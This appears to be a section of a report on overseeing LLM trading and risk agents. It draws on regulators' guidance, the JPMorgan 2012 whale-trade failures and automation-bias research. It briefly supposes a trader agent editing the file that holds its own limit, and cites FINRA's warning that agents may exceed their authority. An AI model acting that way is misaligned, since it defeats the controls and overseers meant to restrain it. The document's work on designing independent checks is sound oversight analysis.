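If the people who profit from the trader agent also write the risk agent's instructions, choose its model and decide what it reads, they control both roles, even if the risk agent has the title "risk manager". The firm would then fail in its duty to separate risk control from the trading desk, even if the two agents ran on different models. If someone outside the desk controlled the risk agent, the firm could satisfy the organisational part of that duty with both agents on one model, although the agents might then make the same mistakes.

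TradingAgents takes minutes to reach a decision, so a debating risk team like its own could not raise an alert within five seconds. Code would have to raise the alert, and the agents could then help a person work out the cause.

Firms should test and approve prompt edits and changes of backbone model as they do other substantial updates, because even a shorter report format can change an agent's recommendations, as it did in Jia and colleagues' system. This requires keeping the model version fixed, since a firm can't approve an update that its supplier makes without notice.

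A risk agent could contribute most where no one has written a numerical limit. For example, an agent that reads company descriptions might detect that eight of a fund's ten holdings depend on the same customer. It could then flag this for a person to review, while the code continued to enforce the existing limits.

### What supervisors have said about agents

Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond the authority their user intended, and reason through so many steps that their decisions become hard to trace. The report creates no new rules, but it suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict what agents can do.

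The FCA took a similar approach in *AI and the FCA* (2025), saying it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies partly on the UK's senior managers regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm. In January 2026 it opened a review of the long-term effects of AI, including agents, on retail finance. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. That statement concerned services to retail investors, so it applies to a trading firm only by analogy.

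The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) went further towards separate guidance. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk at financial institutions. The draft explicitly includes AI agents and covers board oversight, an inventory of the AI a firm uses, and controls that get stricter as the possible harm increases.

In the US, the main guidance on checking banks' models changed in April 2026. The 2011 text, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, had required "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. Under that text, effective challenge depended on those people's incentives, competence and influence. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) confirms that three federal banking agencies have rescinded the 2011 text. According to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory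 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the replacement still emphasises independent challenge.

However, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI from the replacement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on statistical or economic theory. In a bank's version of the Norvale pipeline, it would therefore not cover the language models or the 5% gate, but it could cover a statistical estimate of Norvale's volatility that the risk agent reads.

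The OCC says the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, even for the models it covers. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Until they issue something more specific, a bank that wants independent challenge of its agents has to design it without a detailed US standard for model risk, though its duties under trading rules still apply.

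### How JPMorgan's risk control failed

JPMorgan had risk staff, limits, a group that reviewed models and a group that checked prices, all formally separate from the traders, but these controls did not prevent a loss of at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) reconstructed the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, ran a portfolio of credit derivatives in London. These contracts gain or lose value as investors become more or less worried that companies will fail to pay their debts. The bank described the portfolio as protection against losses elsewhere. Its net size grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at year-end and $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The positions became so large that the traders couldn't sell them without moving the market against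 themselves.

The office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April 2012, which gave the bank warning of the danger. That is about four breaches per trading day, so many must have been the same problem appearing under several measures. One measure, the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in credit prices, exceeded its limit by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in April. According to the Subcommittee, the bank largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

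In early 2012, another of the bank's risk measures estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The estimate was close to the final loss partly by luck, since it described an extreme outcome and the portfolio later changed. But a warning of that size deserved an investigation, and the risk manager had it before most of the losses occurred.

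### A new model that halved the measured risk

The best-known limit was on value at risk, which JPMorgan calculated as the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in twenty. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. Senior management, including the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million.

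At the end of that month, the bank adopted a new value-at-risk model that an analyst in the Chief Investment Office had developed. The old model put the office's value at risk for 27 January at $132 million, and the new one put it at $66 million. The change ended the breach even though the traders had not reduced their positions, and it gave them room to add more.

JPMorgan's task force later found that staff ran the new model partly by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula was wrong. It should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the result should be 10 / 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10 / 210, or 4.8%. The task force concluded that this error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk. In May the bank returned to the old model and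 restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

A fund would repeat this mistake if it let the trader agent's developers supply the program that calculates the risk agent's figures. The risk agent could compare every order with the limit correctly and still approve too much risk. Running the old and new programs side by side, and asking someone outside the desk to explain a difference as large as $66 million, would be a better test than checking whether the new figure is below the limit.

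### Prices that the traders chose

Traders also estimated the portfolio's value each day. Dealers quote a price to buy a contract and a higher price to sell it, and the office had usually valued its contracts near the midpoint. From January 2012 the traders increasingly chose more favourable prices within that range. If dealers will buy a contract at 98 and sell it at 102, a holder that records it at 101 instead of 100 reports a smaller loss on the same contract.

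By 16 March, the traders' own spreadsheet showed that these choices had hidden $432 million in losses. JPMorgan's investment bank, which held similar contracts, generally valued them near the midpoint, and trading partners began to dispute the office's prices. The bank therefore had several ways to discover the problem.

JPMorgan also had a valuation control group to test the traders' prices. The group had outside prices for comparison, but it accepted differences within a range and largely let the traders' figures stand. In July 2012 the bank lowered its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

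Most of the evidence needed for a check was available in the breached limits, a projected loss and prices from outside the office. The clearest failure was of authority, because nobody on the risk side forced the traders to reduce the portfolio when it broke a limit, and managers could raise the limit instead. With the new model, the risk staff's errors were not independent of the traders' errors, because the traders' own office had produced the number that the risk staff used to judge it. The valuation group had its own evidence but gave too much weight to the figures it was supposed to test.

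The case is weak evidence of how often separate risk functions fail, because Senate committees investigate disasters, not the losses that risk managers prevent. The Subcommittee also knew the outcome when it judged the warnings. However, the sequence of the bank's responses to its limits does not depend on hindsight. An agent pipeline would behave the same way if the risk agent could only comment on a breach, or if the trader agent could edit the file containing the limit.

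### What a human supervisor can review

Both sets of trading rules rely on people to approve changes, respond to alerts and authorise exceptions. How much of this work they can do properly depends on how much time they have.

If each order comes with 4,000 words of reports and debate, a person reading 240 words a minute needs almost 17 minutes per order. That person could read the material for about 21 orders in six hours, with no time left to open a filing or question an agent. At 50 orders an hour, the same person has 72 seconds for each, enough to read about 290 of the 4,000 words.

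Reading a random sample would miss many isolated errors. If 2 of 100 orders are bad and the supervisor examines 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad order is only 36%. Code should therefore flag some orders for the supervisor, such as those that depend on unverified news, come close to a limit, or have figures that don't match the broker's records. A small random sample remains useful because it can reveal problems that the code doesn't recognise. For the selected orders, the supervisor needs the original source as well as the agents' reports, because without the source they can test only whether a report is consistent.

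Alerts help only if someone reads them. At Knight Capital, an internal system sent 97 emails that referred to the fault before the market opened. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not read them when they arrived. If an agent team writes a paragraph of cautions under every order, people could similarly miss the one important warning.

People also tend to follow a machine's recommendation when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked students to watch instruments during a simulated flight, some with the help of an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it, even though both groups had the same reliable instruments.

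Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. All of them were skilled readers who could see the original image, so giving a trading supervisor the filing is necessary but may not be enough.

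A well-written explanation can weaken oversight. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Neither experiment involved trading supervisors, who may be more careful because they have money at stake, or less careful because they see many more recommendations and usually find them acceptable.

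It may help to have the supervisor form a view before seeing the agents' proposal. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide for themselves before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked them less. For a large Norvale purchase, the supervisor could read the company's announcement, check the current holding and the owner's limit, and write down the largest purchase that seemed reasonable before the screen showed the agents' proposal. This takes several minutes per order, so the fund could use it for only a few large or unusual trades a day and would have to leave the rest to limits in code.
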